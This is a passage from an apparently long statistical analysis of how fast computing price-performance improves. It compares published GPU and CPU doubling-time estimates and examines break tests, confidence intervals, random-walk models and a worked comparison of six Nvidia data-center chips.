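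Coyle and Hampton (2023) later provided evidence from a single series. Their paper, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 using benchmark scores and release prices for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. They allowed the growth rate to change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because shrinking transistors had stopped bringing proportional savings in power around 2004, after which heat kept makers from raising clock speeds, and 2015 to space the dates evenly. They then allowed for a change in 2015 in Epoch AI's data on 470 GPUs, with prices in 2021 dollars.

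| Period | CPUs, average of four benchmarks | CPUs, whole-number tasks completed per hour | GPUs, 32-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | – |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 5.9 years | 3.7 years |

The doubling time of 21 years is misleading for parallel work such as AI, because two of the four benchmarks measure how quickly a CPU finishes a single task. By one of these, the cost of computing rose after 2015. The middle column measures throughput, which benefits fully from the extra cores in newer CPUs, but it still shows a clear slowdown.

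Coyle and Hampton give the GPU rate after 2015 as 8.1 percent a year, but this is a slope in base-10 logarithms, or 0.081 orders of magnitude a year, which equals ordinary growth of 21 percent. Epoch AI's slope of 0.122 orders of magnitude a year for the same GPUs lies between Coyle and Hampton's two rates, which confirms that their rates are logarithmic. Someone who took 8.1 percent as ordinary growth would get a doubling time of nearly nine years.

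The working paper's abstract doesn't fit its CPU regressions very well. It dates the slowdown from the mid-2010s "but not earlier", yet the slope for CPUs falls more in 2005 (from 0.195 to 0.090) than in 2015 (from 0.090 to 0.014). Hampton's later journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, dates the slowdown from 2010.

Coyle and Hampton also combined CPUs and GPUs into one index. Since they had no data on how much people used each, they tried several assumptions. The combined doubling time after 2015 was 3.6 years if GPUs reached half of all computing by the end of the period, and 16 years if they reached only 5 percent.

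For GPUs alone, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date. A single trend line through Epoch AI's data from 2006 to 2021 gives about 2.5 years, but the same data give 3.7 years after 2015. One possible reason is that peak 32-bit performance figures leave out tensor cores, which began to take up chip area in 2017. But differences in period can't explain the whole gap between Epoch AI and AI Impacts. From 2011 to 2015, when both had data, Coyle and Hampton's fast rate for all GPUs conflicts with the slow rate AI Impacts found for the best ones.

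### A jump in level or a change in growth rate

In the long run, a lasting change in the growth rate matters far more than a one-time jump in level. Suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years. After a fourfold jump, it stays at four times the original trend. If the doubling time instead falls to 1.5 years, price-performance is no higher at first, but it reaches 6 times the original trend after ten years and 40 times after twenty. A forecaster who confuses the two changes will be badly wrong even if the fit to past data is good.

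A regression can include both kinds of break:

ln y = a + bt + cD + d(t − t*)D

Here t* is the date of the break, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient c measures the jump in level, and d measures the change in growth rate.

Nordhaus left out the c term, as did Coyle and Hampton. Their method, called a spline regression, makes the lines for neighboring periods meet at the break. It works well if growth speeds up or slows down smoothly, but a jump can show up as a change in the growth rate.

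For example, suppose price-performance doubles every 2.5 years throughout a ten-year series and also jumps twofold at the end of year seven. A spline with its break at the end of year five would show a doubling time of 2.6 years in the first half and 1.5 years in the second, even though the underlying rate stayed the same.

### Tests for a known and an unknown date

When the date of a possible break is known in advance, the usual test is the Chow test. It is named after Gregory Chow, an economist who also wrote one of the first studies of computer prices. The test asks whether two separate lines fit the data much better than one:

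1. Fit one line to all n points and add up the squared errors. Call the sum S.
2. Fit separate lines before and after the date and add up their squared errors. Call the sums S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)].

The 2 is the number of coefficients the second line adds, and the 4 is the total for both lines. A large F means that splitting the data reduced the error by more than chance would.

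Fitting one line to Epoch AI's twelve quarterly averages for 2023 to 2025 leaves a sum of squared errors of 0.235, while fitting two lines, split at mid-2024, leaves 0.028. The F statistic for a break is 29, far above the threshold of about 4.5 for the usual 5 percent level.

That threshold assumes that the researcher chose the date before seeing the data. Anyone who looks at the chart first and then tests the most striking date will find breaks too often. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method for unknown dates, which can also find several breaks:

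1. Try every possible date, or set of dates, that leaves enough points in each period.
2. Keep the dates with the smallest total of squared errors.
3. Add another break only if it reduces the errors by more than a search through random data normally would. This threshold is higher than the Chow test's.

In Epoch AI's data, the best-fitting date for a single break is between the third and fourth quarters of 2024, just before the first GB200 sales. A break there leaves squared errors of 0.024, compared with 0.028 for dates three or six months earlier, so the estimated date isn't very precise. Adding a second break in early 2025 cuts the remaining error by almost two thirds, but two of the three fitted lines then cover only three calendar quarters each.

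Nordhaus had similar trouble dating the breaks in his long-run computing series. His Chow test gave 1944 as the most likely date of the wartime break, but the data couldn't clearly distinguish that year from the years around it. A break clearly occurred, since progress went from almost nothing to over 50 percent a year. His later slowdown is harder to date. In the 2001 draft, based on 107 machines, the slow decades were the 1960s and 1970s. In the 2007 regression, based on 235 machines, the only slow decade was 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus left the slowdown's timing and cause open.

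GPU studies test for much smaller changes with less data. In Coyle and Hampton's regression, the drop in the GPU slope in 2015 is 0.061 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard error of 0.023. This drop is statistically significant, but one smaller than about 0.045 would not have been. Even with 470 GPUs, the test would therefore have missed a lengthening of the doubling time from 2.1 to 3.0 years.

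Del Sozzo and colleagues could price 68 GPUs. With that sample size, the standard error would be about 2.6 times as large if the scatter and time span were similar. The test would then detect a slowdown only if the doubling time lengthened from 2.1 to about 12 years. A study of that size can report a single steady rate without much evidence that the rate was steady.

Both tests, in their standard form, treat the errors around the line as independent. But GPUs of one generation share a design, a manufacturing process and a market, so they tend to lie above or below the line together. If 68 GPUs come from a dozen generations, they contain much less information than 68 unrelated observations. The observations in Epoch AI's quarterly series are also related, because the same chips and price estimates appear quarter after quarter. The F of 29 therefore makes the break look much more certain than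 it is.

### General-purpose GPUs, flat years and tensor cores

The earliest candidate for a break is the arrival of general-purpose GPUs around 2006. Epoch AI dropped older GPUs partly because their FLOP/s figures were missing. Even the GeForce 7900 GX2, from 2006, has no published figure, while the GeForce 8800 GTX from the same year does. Epoch AI also doubted that older GPUs were comparable, because CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics, didn't exist until 2007.

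The 2006 cutoff is therefore a choice about which data to trust, and no test can show whether growth changed then. Including the earlier GPUs could change the slope, and underestimating their price-performance would make progress look too fast. Such underestimates could have contributed to the Median Group's short doubling time of 1.5 years, since the early figures came from its dataset.

The two flat stretches in AI Impacts' release-price series, from 2009 to 2011 and from 2017 to early 2020, don't by themselves show that growth slowed, because a series of record prices normally moves in steps. In November 2017, AI Impacts noted that the best value had not improved for almost a year and that such pauses were usual. By early 2020 the pause had lasted about three years, which is stronger evidence of a slowdown. The slower GPU growth that Coyle and Hampton found after 2015 and the rise in street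 prices in 2017 also point to a real slowdown in 32-bit price-performance.

Steps also make the fitted doubling time sensitive to when the series starts and ends. Suppose the best value on the market doubles in one step every four years, and a study fits a line to eight years of data. If the steps come after years two and six, the fitted doubling time is 3.6 years. If the series begins just after one step and ends just before another, it contains only one step and the fitted time is 5.3 years. AI Impacts' release-price series ends three years into a flat stretch, so its doubling time of 3.8 years may be somewhat too long as a guide to later years.

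Tensor cores are the clearest case of a jump. A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed with and without them, so the jump can be measured without a break test. But that comparison can't show how fast the ordinary units would have improved if makers had not used part of the chip for tensor cores.

### The burst of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's spending-weighted series grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2024 gave on average 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. Fitting lines to different parts of the quarterly data produces very different doubling times:

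| Quarters in the fit | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 to late 2024 (8 quarters) | 19% | 4.0 |
| Mid-2023 to mid-2025 (8 quarters) | 58% | 1.5 |
| Early 2024 to late 2025 (8 quarters) | 83% | 1.1 |
| All 12 quarters | 49% | 1.7 |

Moving a two-year window by one year cuts the doubling time from 4.0 to 1.1 years. This spread is almost as wide as the range of published results, although the chips, arithmetic, prices and method stay the same.

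The quarterly figures, again on the scale where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1, fit the explanation that the doubling each year came from one change of chip generation. Growth faded as the shift in spending to Blackwell chips ended, whereas a new growth rate should have continued after the shift was mostly complete.

| Quarter | GB200 and GB300 share of spending | Average performance per dollar | Growth since the previous quarter |
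|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Q3 | 0% | 1.03 | 6% |
| 2024 Q4 | 20% | 1.29 | 25% |
| 2025 Q1 | 47% | 1.60 | 24% |
| 2025 Q2 | 60% | 1.96 | 22% |
| 2025 Q3 | 72% | 2.27 | 16% |
| 2025 Q4 | 79% | 2.32 | 2% |

By the last quarter, growth had fallen to 2 percent, or about 10 percent a year. More switching to Blackwell would also have barely raised the average. If every dollar in that quarter had gone to the GB300, the average would have been 2.33 instead of 2.32, because spending on Google's and Amazon's better-value chips roughly offset the remaining spending on weaker ones.

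Even the later part of the burst depends on using the GB300's 4-bit peak. With its 8-bit peak instead, the average would have been flat at about 1.9 over the last two quarters.

Price-performance gains also vary too much between GPU generations for a single generation to establish a rate. In early 2023, the H100 gave 27 percent more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100. The GB200, which arrived in late 2024, gave 91 percent more than the H100, and the GB300 then gave 32 percent more than the GB200. A three-year series centered on the H100's arrival would probably have shown much slower growth.

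Neither 6 percent nor 100 percent a year is a reasonable rate to extrapolate. The 49 percent average is more credible because it covers both the flat period and the burst, and it gives nearly the same doubling time as the nine-year comparison of the P100 and GB300. But the series begins soon after one major launch and ends when the switch to the next is nearly complete.

Epoch AI ends the series in late 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Extending the series into 2026 with the same method would miss changes in the purchase price of most chips, because the method holds those prices fixed. Rents for older chips rose steeply in early 2026, which suggests that purchase prices may have risen too. If buyers paid 10 percent more for the same chips than a year earlier while consumer prices rose 3 percent, real performance per dollar would fall by about 6 percent,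 but a series with fixed chip prices would show a 3 percent gain.

Nvidia's preliminary specifications put Rubin's 8-bit TPP at about 2.3 times the GB300's highest figure, so whether Rubin continues the trend depends on its price. By a rough calculation, Rubin would provide 49 percent more performance per dollar than the GB300 if it cost 1.6 times as much after inflation, and double the GB300's performance per dollar if it cost 1.2 times as much. It would bring no improvement if it cost 2.3 times as much.

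The average would also respond slowly to a new chip. GB200 chips accounted for a fifth of spending in their first quarter. If Rubin had the same share and gave 49 percent more performance per dollar than everything else on sale, the average for that quarter would rise by only 10 percent. Most of the gain would come in later quarters, so a series that ended in that quarter would miss it, and growth would look too fast in a series that began then.

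## How wide the confidence intervals should be

Chips scatter around any trend line, so a study of slightly different chips would find a slightly different doubling time. A confidence interval estimates how large that difference could be. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 of 100 repeated studies would produce a 95 percent interval that contains the true doubling time. Most published intervals for GPU trends rest on the assumption that every data point is independent, which is rarely true.

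### The standard error of a slope

The standard error is the typical chance error in an estimate. For a log-linear fit through n chips, the standard error of the slope b takes three steps:

1. Measure each chip's vertical distance from the line, called its residual, on the logarithmic scale.
2. Add up the squared residuals, divide by n − 2 and take the square root. The result, s, is the typical scatter around the line.
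3. Divide s by the square root of Σ (t − mean t)².

The line fitted to the four invented chips A to D has a slope of 0.302, and its squared residuals add up to 0.051. The scatter is therefore √(0.051 / 2) = 0.160, and the standard error of the slope is 0.160 / √36.75 = 0.026. With only four points, a 90 percent interval extends 2.92 standard errors to each side, from 0.225 to 0.379. With hundreds of chips, the multiplier for a 90 percent interval falls from 2.92 to 1.645, and the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 1.96.

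If the chips are evenly spaced over L years, step 3 simplifies to

standard error ≈ 3.46 × s / (L × √n)

Halving the standard error takes either four times as many chips or a period twice as long. A longer period usually includes more chips, and doubling both cuts the error to about a third. The next table shows the approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time, in years, assuming that the true doubling time is 2.5 years and that chips typically lie a factor of two above or below the trend line.

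| Chips | 5 years of data | 10 years of data | 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5–7.8 | 1.9–3.8 | 2.1–3.0 |
| 100 | 1.9–3.8 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.3–2.7 |
| 400 | 2.1–3.0 | 2.3–2.7 | 2.4–2.6 |

In Epoch AI's 2022 results, the slope interval for 26 AI GPUs is 4.3 times as wide as the one for all 470 GPUs, almost exactly the ratio expected from sample size alone (the square root of 470 / 26). The interval for the 91 GPUs with a 16-bit performance figure is 4.2 times as wide as the one for all 470, compared with the 2.3 times expected from sample size. The shorter period covered by the 16-bit data probably explains much of the difference, since Nvidia's data-center GPUs had no 16-bit hardware before 2016.

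### From the slope to the doubling time

The doubling time is ln 2 / b, where b is the slope, so converting both ends of a slope interval gives an interval for the doubling time. For the four invented chips, this interval runs from 1.8 to 3.1 years. The estimate of 2.3 years is closer to the lower end because lowering the slope lengthens the doubling time more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. If the slope interval includes zero, the doubling-time interval has no upper limit.

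Del Sozzo and colleagues use a shortcut called the delta method, which replaces the curve ln 2 / b with its tangent at the estimated slope:

- standard error of the doubling time = (ln 2 / b²) × standard error of b
- standard error of yearly growth = e^b × standard error of b

Adding and subtracting a multiple of these errors always gives a symmetrical interval. That does little harm when the slope is precise. Del Sozzo and colleagues show their per-dollar intervals only in a chart, but their R², the share of variation that the line explains, makes it possible to estimate one:

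standard error of b = b × √[(1 − R²) / (R² × (n − 2))]

For 16-bit performance per dollar, R² is 0.90 and n is 68, so the standard error is 0.342 × √(0.10 / 59.4) = 0.014. The 90 percent interval is then about 37 to 44 percent growth a year, or 1.9 to 2.2 years per doubling, with or without the delta method. (The published intervals may differ slightly, because they use robust standard errors, which usually allow for scatter that varies over time.)

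The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. For Epoch AI's 26 AI GPUs, it would give an interval of 1.4 to 2.8 years, while the published interval is 1.54 to 3.13 years.

AI Impacts and, for its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI used the bootstrap instead. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Draw n points at random from the n data points, putting each one back after drawing it. Some points appear several times and others not at all.
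2. Fit a line to the drawn points and record its slope.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For a 90 percent interval, discard the lowest 5 percent and the highest 5 percent of the slopes.

The bootstrap doesn't use a tangent-line approximation, so it preserves the asymmetry of the doubling-time interval. It also works when the scatter doesn't follow a bell curve. But resampling points one at a time treats them as independent, as the ordinary formula does.

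### The published intervals side by side

AI Impacts and Epoch AI's 2022 study give 95 percent intervals, while the later studies give 90 percent intervals. On the slope scale, a 95 percent interval is about 19 percent wider than a 90 percent interval from the same data. The last two columns of the table give 95 percent intervals for all the results. The figures for Del Sozzo and colleagues come from the R² calculation above.

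| Series | Points in the fit | Published interval (years per doubling) | Level | At 95% (years per doubling) | Yearly growth at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit, street prices | Up to about 320 | 4.9–5.4 | 95% | 4.9–5.4 | 14–15% |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit, street prices | Up to about 60 | 2.6–3.3 | 95% | 2.6–3.3 | 23–30% |
| AI Impacts, 16-bit multiply-add, street prices | Up to about 60 | 1.2–1.6 | 95% | 1.2–1.6 | 56–78% |
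| Epoch AI 2022, all GPUs | 470 | 2.24–2.72 | 95% | 2.24–2.72 | 29–36% |
| Epoch AI 2022, 16-bit | 91 | 1.69–3.62 | 95% | 1.69–3.62 | 21–51% |
| Epoch AI 2022, AI GPUs | 26 | 1.54–3.13 | 95% | 1.54–3.13 | 25–57% |
| Epoch AI 2022, top GPUs | 57 | 2.54–3.52 | 95% | 2.54–3.52 | 22–31% |
| Epoch AI 2023, AI chips | 33 | 1.6–2.9 | 90% | 1.5–3.1 | 25–57% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 68 | In a chart only | 90% | 1.9–2.2 | 37–45% |
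| Epoch AI 2026 | 12 quarters | 1.4–2.3 | 90% | 1.3–2.4 | 33–69% |

AI Impacts gives a 32-bit interval of 16.3 to 18.1 years per tenfold improvement, or 4.9 to 5.4 years per doubling, which doesn't overlap with Epoch AI's 2.24 to 2.72 years for all GPUs. The two slopes are about ten standard errors apart, too far for chance error as the two groups measured it to explain the gap, so the explanation must lie in what each group measured. Even if the AI Impacts interval were ten times as wide on the slope scale, its short end would be 3.4 years, still outside Epoch AI's interval.

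Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a conservative test of whether two estimates differ. Estimates whose intervals don't overlap differ significantly, but estimates whose intervals overlap slightly can too. Epoch AI's intervals for all GPUs and for top GPUs overlap between 2.54 and 2.72 years, yet Epoch AI calls the difference significant. A rough check suggests it is borderline significant. The slopes are 0.122 and 0.102 orders of magnitude a year, a difference of 0.020, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.010 if the two estimates are independent. They aren't quite independent, because the full set of 470 GPUs includes the top GPUs.

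### Why the intervals are too narrow

AI Impacts' street-price series has the narrowest confidence interval for 32-bit arithmetic. It uses the lowest price per unit of performance in each ten-day period, and the same GPU can set that minimum for months. Each repetition counts as a new observation, although it adds almost no information about the long-run trend.

Entering each of the four invented chips ten times leaves the slope at 0.302 but reduces the standard error from 0.026 to 0.006. The 90 percent interval for the doubling time shrinks from 1.8–3.1 years to 2.2–2.4 years, even though the copies add no new evidence.

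AI Impacts provides its bootstrap script but doesn't explain in the text which data the script resamples. If it resamples the ten-day minimums, the interval has this problem. If the roughly 320 minimums contain only as much information as 32 independent ones, the interval would be 3.2 times as wide on the slope scale, which corresponds to about 4.4 to 6.1 years per doubling.

Lists that count each GPU once have a milder form of the problem, because GPUs of the same generation tend to lie on the same side of the fitted line. Statisticians call such groups clusters. If the average cluster has m GPUs whose residuals have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √[1 + (m − 1) × r].

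Del Sozzo and colleagues' 68 priced GPUs come from about 12 generations, an average of 5.7 per generation. If the errors for GPUs in the same generation had a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the standard error would be 1.8 times as large. The 90 percent interval for growth in 16-bit performance per dollar would widen from 37–44 percent a year to 35–47 percent. The estimate would still be fairly precise because the data cover 18 years. The paper's robust standard errors don't account for this correlation unless they also allow for clustering, which the paper doesn't mention.

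Better statistics wouldn't help with the choice of method, which no published interval covers. AI Impacts' own alternatives show how large this uncertainty is. Its 95 percent interval for 32-bit arithmetic runs from 16.3 to 18.1 years per tenfold improvement, but nearly every other way it analyzed the data gave a result outside that range:

| Change in the analysis | Years per tenfold improvement |
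|---|---|
| None (street prices, 2011–2020) | 17 |
| Stop before the 2017 price rise | 16 |
| Add the error-prone Kaggle prices | 16 |
| Release prices since 2011 | 13.5 |
| Release prices since 2007 | 12.5 |
| Kaggle prices alone | 12 |

In 2022, Epoch AI judged a doubling time of two to three years plausible, a range that allows for some of this uncertainty. It is about twice as wide as the 95 percent interval for all GPUs, and it includes the results for AI GPUs (2.07 years) and top GPUs (2.95 years), which both fall outside that interval.

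In Del Sozzo and colleagues' analysis, counting sparsity raises 16-bit growth per dollar to 50 percent a year. That is also outside the interval for dense figures, even after the correction for clusters. A range meant to cover any reasonable definition of how fast computing gets cheaper must therefore be much wider than one study's interval.

### The quarterly series recalculated

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is based on only twelve quarterly averages, weighted by spending, which can be recalculated from its published table. The figures below are our own calculations from that table, and Epoch AI did not publish them.

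| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Natural logarithm | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.917 | −0.087 | −0.338 | 0.251 |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.866 | −0.144 | −0.238 | 0.095 |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.866 | −0.144 | −0.139 | −0.005 |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.895 | −0.111 | −0.039 | −0.073 |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.944 | −0.058 | 0.061 | −0.119 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.975 | −0.025 | 0.161 | −0.186 |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.034 | 0.033 | 0.260 | −0.227 |
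| 2024 Q4 | 1.288 | 0.253 | 0.360 | −0.107 |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.603 | 0.472 | 0.460 | 0.012 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.963 | 0.674 | 0.560 | 0.115 |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.269 | 0.819 | 0.660 | 0.160 |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.325 | 0.844 | 0.759 | 0.084 |

The usual calculation goes as follows:

1. The slope is 3.567 / 8.94 = 0.399, which is growth of 49 percent a year.
2. The squared residuals add up to 0.235, so the scatter is √(0.235 / 10) = 0.153.
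3. The standard error of the slope is 0.153 / √8.94 = 0.051.
4. For twelve points, a 90 percent interval extends 1.81 standard errors to each side. The slope is then between 0.306 and 0.492, or 36 to 64 percent growth a year.

Epoch AI's bootstrap gave 36 to 66 percent. The close match suggests that it, too, treated the quarters as independent.

But the residuals start positive, stay negative for six quarters and then turn positive again. Multiplying each residual by the next one, adding up the eleven products and dividing by the sum of the squared residuals gives an autocorrelation of 0.153 / 0.235 = 0.65, where zero would mean that neighboring quarters were unrelated.

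A common rough correction multiplies the standard error by √[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], where r is this correlation. Here the factor is √(1.65 / 0.35) = 2.2, which raises the standard error to 0.111. The 90 percent interval widens to 22–82 percent growth a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 to 3.5 years. In effect, the twelve quarters provide as much information as two or three independent quarters.

This correction is meant for long series, but a version calculated for exactly twelve points gives a factor of 2.1 and an interval of 23 to 80 percent, so the approximation makes little difference. The correlation of 0.65 is a bigger concern, because twelve residuals are too few to determine it precisely and estimates from short series tend to be too low.

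Using only the first and last quarters gives a slope of (0.844 + 0.087) / 2.75 = 0.338, or growth of 40 percent a year and a doubling time of 2.0 years. The fitted line is steeper because the first quarter lies far above it. Replacing the GB300's 4-bit peak with its 8-bit peak and refitting the line to all twelve quarters also gives growth of 40 percent a year. Both results are within Epoch AI's interval, but near its lower end.

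### A random walk with drift

A GPU's price-performance can deviate from the trend temporarily or permanently. If one chip has an unusually high price, the next may be back on the trend. But when makers add tensor cores, later chips keep the gain and build on it. Fitting a regression line means assuming that every deviation is temporary.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model in which every deviation is permanent, called a random walk with drift:

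y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n(t) is a random shock. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so the shocks accumulate. The best estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, which depends only on the first and last points:

estimated drift = [y(last) − y(first)] / m

where m is the number of yearly changes. All the points between the ends cancel out. They matter only for estimating K, the typical size of a shock. The standard error of the drift is K / √m, so having more chips per year doesn't reduce it once each year's level is known. Only more years do.

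In this model, the right estimate of annual growth for Epoch AI's quarterly series is the 40 percent from the end points, not the 49 percent from the regression. The quarterly changes have a standard deviation of 0.096, which gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 14 to 73 percent growth a year, or 1.3 to 5.4 years per doubling. This interval is still too narrow, because changes in consecutive quarters have a correlation of about 0.6.

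Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, by going back to past dates and forecasting costs that were already known. With five yearly changes behind each forecast, they could make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The random walk forecast better on average than a regression line, especially over short horizons. Its squared errors should grow with the horizon τ according to

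average squared error = K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. The model fitted much better once Farmer and Lafond allowed each shock to carry over partly into the next year. Longer histories also gave better forecasts, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. Some of the 53 series had structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effect.

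Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line for the size of the shocks is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × the yearly rate of improvement on the logarithmic scale. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a rate of 0.342 for 16-bit performance per dollar, which gives a K of 0.28. Over 18 years, the standard error of the drift would be 0.28 / √18 = 0.066, nearly five times the 0.014 from the regression. The 90 percent interval for the doubling time widens from 1.9–2.2 years to 1.5–3.0 years, or to 1.4–3.6 years if shocks carry over from one year to the next as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's data.

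These figures use K from other technologies, so they are only a rough guide to GPUs. The random walk may also overstate the uncertainty, since part of the scatter in GPU data comes from temporary pricing and errors in recorded prices. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two models' estimates.

The difference is much larger for forecasts. Growth of 40.8 percent a year makes computing per dollar about 31 times as high after ten years. The regression's 90 percent interval for the slope gives a range of 24 to 39 times. With K at 0.28, the basic random walk gives a range of 5 to 190 times. Nearly two thirds of the random walk's squared error comes from future shocks, which would remain even if researchers knew the past growth rate exactly.

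Replacing time with another predictor may not help much. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts that extend a trend over time with forecasts from Wright's law, which links falling costs to total units produced. Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

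## Moving from one published figure to another

The calculations behind any two published doubling times differ in several choices, so the gap between the results can't show the effect of a single choice. Repeating the calculation on one small set of chips, with one choice changed each time, gives a better idea of how large each effect is.

### Six Nvidia chips

The table lists six of Nvidia's main data-center GPUs. Dates are in decimal years, prices are in nominal dollars and all peaks are dense.

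| Chip | Date | Price (dollars) | 32-bit peak without tensor cores (TFLOP/s) | Best 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016.5 | 5,699 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 299 |
| V100 | 2017.4 | 8,200 | 15 | 120 | 1,920 |
| A100 | 2020.4 | 15,000 | 19 | 312 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 2022.8 | 30,000 | 66 | 990 | 15,840 |
| B200 | 2024.9 | 34,600 | 75 | 2,250 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2025.5 | 39,800 | 75 | 2,250 | 54,000 |

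The P100's launch price is from TechPowerUp and its peaks are from the data sheet by NVIDIA (2016), both for the version that fits a standard server slot. The table's V100 price is the P100's plus $2,500, inferred from a report by AIwire (2017) that the DGX-1, Nvidia's eight-GPU server, cost $20,000 more with V100s than with P100s. The V100's 32-bit peak is from *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU* (Feldman, 2017), and its 16-bit peak is from the launch announcement by NVIDIA (2017).

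The A100's price and peaks come from Epoch AI's hardware dataset. For the H100, the table uses Epoch AI's assumed 2023 price of $30,000 and a 32-bit peak of one fifteenth of the 16-bit peak. Jensen Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and the table uses the geometric mean of that range. For the B300, it adds 15 percent to the B200 price, the midpoint of the 10 to 20 percent premium that Epoch AI considers in its sales model. The 4-bit peaks behind the two Blackwell TPP figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the other Blackwell peaks come from Nvidia's board specifications.

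Dividing peak by price gives the following figures. They and all the growth rates calculated from them are arithmetic, not published estimates.

| Chip | 32-bit GFLOP/s per dollar | 16-bit GFLOP/s per dollar | TPP per thousand dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 1.63 | 3.28 | 52 |
| V100 | 1.83 | 14.6 | 234 |
| A100 | 1.27 | 20.8 | 333 |
| H100 | 2.20 | 33.0 | 528 |
| B200 | 2.17 | 65.0 | 1,040 |
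| B300 | 1.88 | 56.5 | 1,357 |

The base case is a log-linear fit through all six chips in nominal dollars. Each of the other rows changes one thing. The real-dollar row assumes steady inflation of 3 percent a year.

| Change | 32-bit | Best 16-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% a year, 26 years | 31% a year, 2.6 years | 34% a year, 2.4 years |
| Real dollars | 6% a year, 12 years | 35% a year, 2.3 years | 38% a year, 2.2 years |
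| P100 left out | 3% a year, 23 years | 20% a year, 3.7 years | 24% a year, 3.2 years |
| End points only | 2% a year, 43 years | 37% a year, 2.2 years | 44% a year, 1.9 years |

The choice of number precision affects the slope most. Going from ordinary 32-bit speed to the best 16-bit speed adds 0.105 orders of magnitude a year. Leaving out the P100 lowers the 16-bit slope by 0.035, using only the end points raises it by 0.021, and adjusting prices for inflation raises it by 0.013. The inflation adjustment adds the same 0.013 in the 32-bit column, but the slope there is so small that this cuts the doubling time from 26 to 12 years.

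The doubling time is 26 years because price rose almost as much as performance. From the P100 to the B300, peak general-purpose 32-bit performance rose eightfold and the price sevenfold. Few people buy a B300 for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the figure is a poor measure of what buyers gained. It also depends heavily on what counts as "32-bit". If the series switches to tensor cores with TF32 from the A100 onward, as Del Sozzo and colleagues do, price-performance across the same six chips grows 41 percent a year and doubles every 2.0 years.

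The P100 matters so much because it is the only one of the six chips without tensor cores. Leaving it out removes the jump between the first two, where 16-bit performance per dollar rose more than fourfold in under a year.

Errors in the prices have smaller effects on the 16-bit result:

- Zheng and colleagues' figure of $92 per TFLOP/s implies a V100 price of about $11,000. Using it shortens the doubling time from 2.6 to 2.4 years.
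- Microway's *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Price Analysis* lists the same P100 card at $7,374, because resellers set their own prices. Raising both the P100's price and the V100's to match also gives 2.4 years.
- The highest release price in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data is $55,000, which probably belongs to the B300. At that price, the doubling time is 2.8 years.

Mixing dense and sparse peaks causes a similar error. Alpha One Index's *AI Infrastructure Index* lists the H100 at its dense 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s but the B200 at 4,500 TFLOP/s, twice its dense figure. Someone who copied both numbers would get a doubling time of 2.3 years.

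### Adding the server

Whether the price includes the server matters more than any of those corrections. Four of the six chips have a price for a complete eight-GPU machine from around the time they launched. AIwire gives $129,000 for the DGX-1 with P100s and $149,000 with V100s. Epoch AI cites $199,000 for the DGX A100 in its sales model, along with a SemiAnalysis estimate of $270,000 for an H100 server.

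| Chip | GPU price (dollars) | One eighth of the server (dollars) | GPU's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 5,699 | 16,125 | 35% |
| V100 | 8,200 | 18,625 | 44% |
| A100 | 15,000 | 24,875 | 60% |
| H100 | 30,000 | 33,750 | 89% |

Across these four chips, 16-bit performance per dollar grows 35 percent a year at the GPU's own price and 52 percent a year at the server price. GPU prices rose more than fivefold, while server prices only doubled. The server calculation uses a 16-bit peak of 21.2 TFLOP/s for the P100, NVIDIA's figure for the faster version in the DGX-1.

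The comparison is rough because the first three servers are Nvidia's own premium product and the fourth is a more generic design. The 89 percent is also too high, since SemiAnalysis put the eight H100s at $195,000 of the $270,000, or 72 percent. With that lower H100 price, price-performance based on the GPU's price alone grows 39 percent a year, still far below 52 percent.

### From 5.1 years to 2.46

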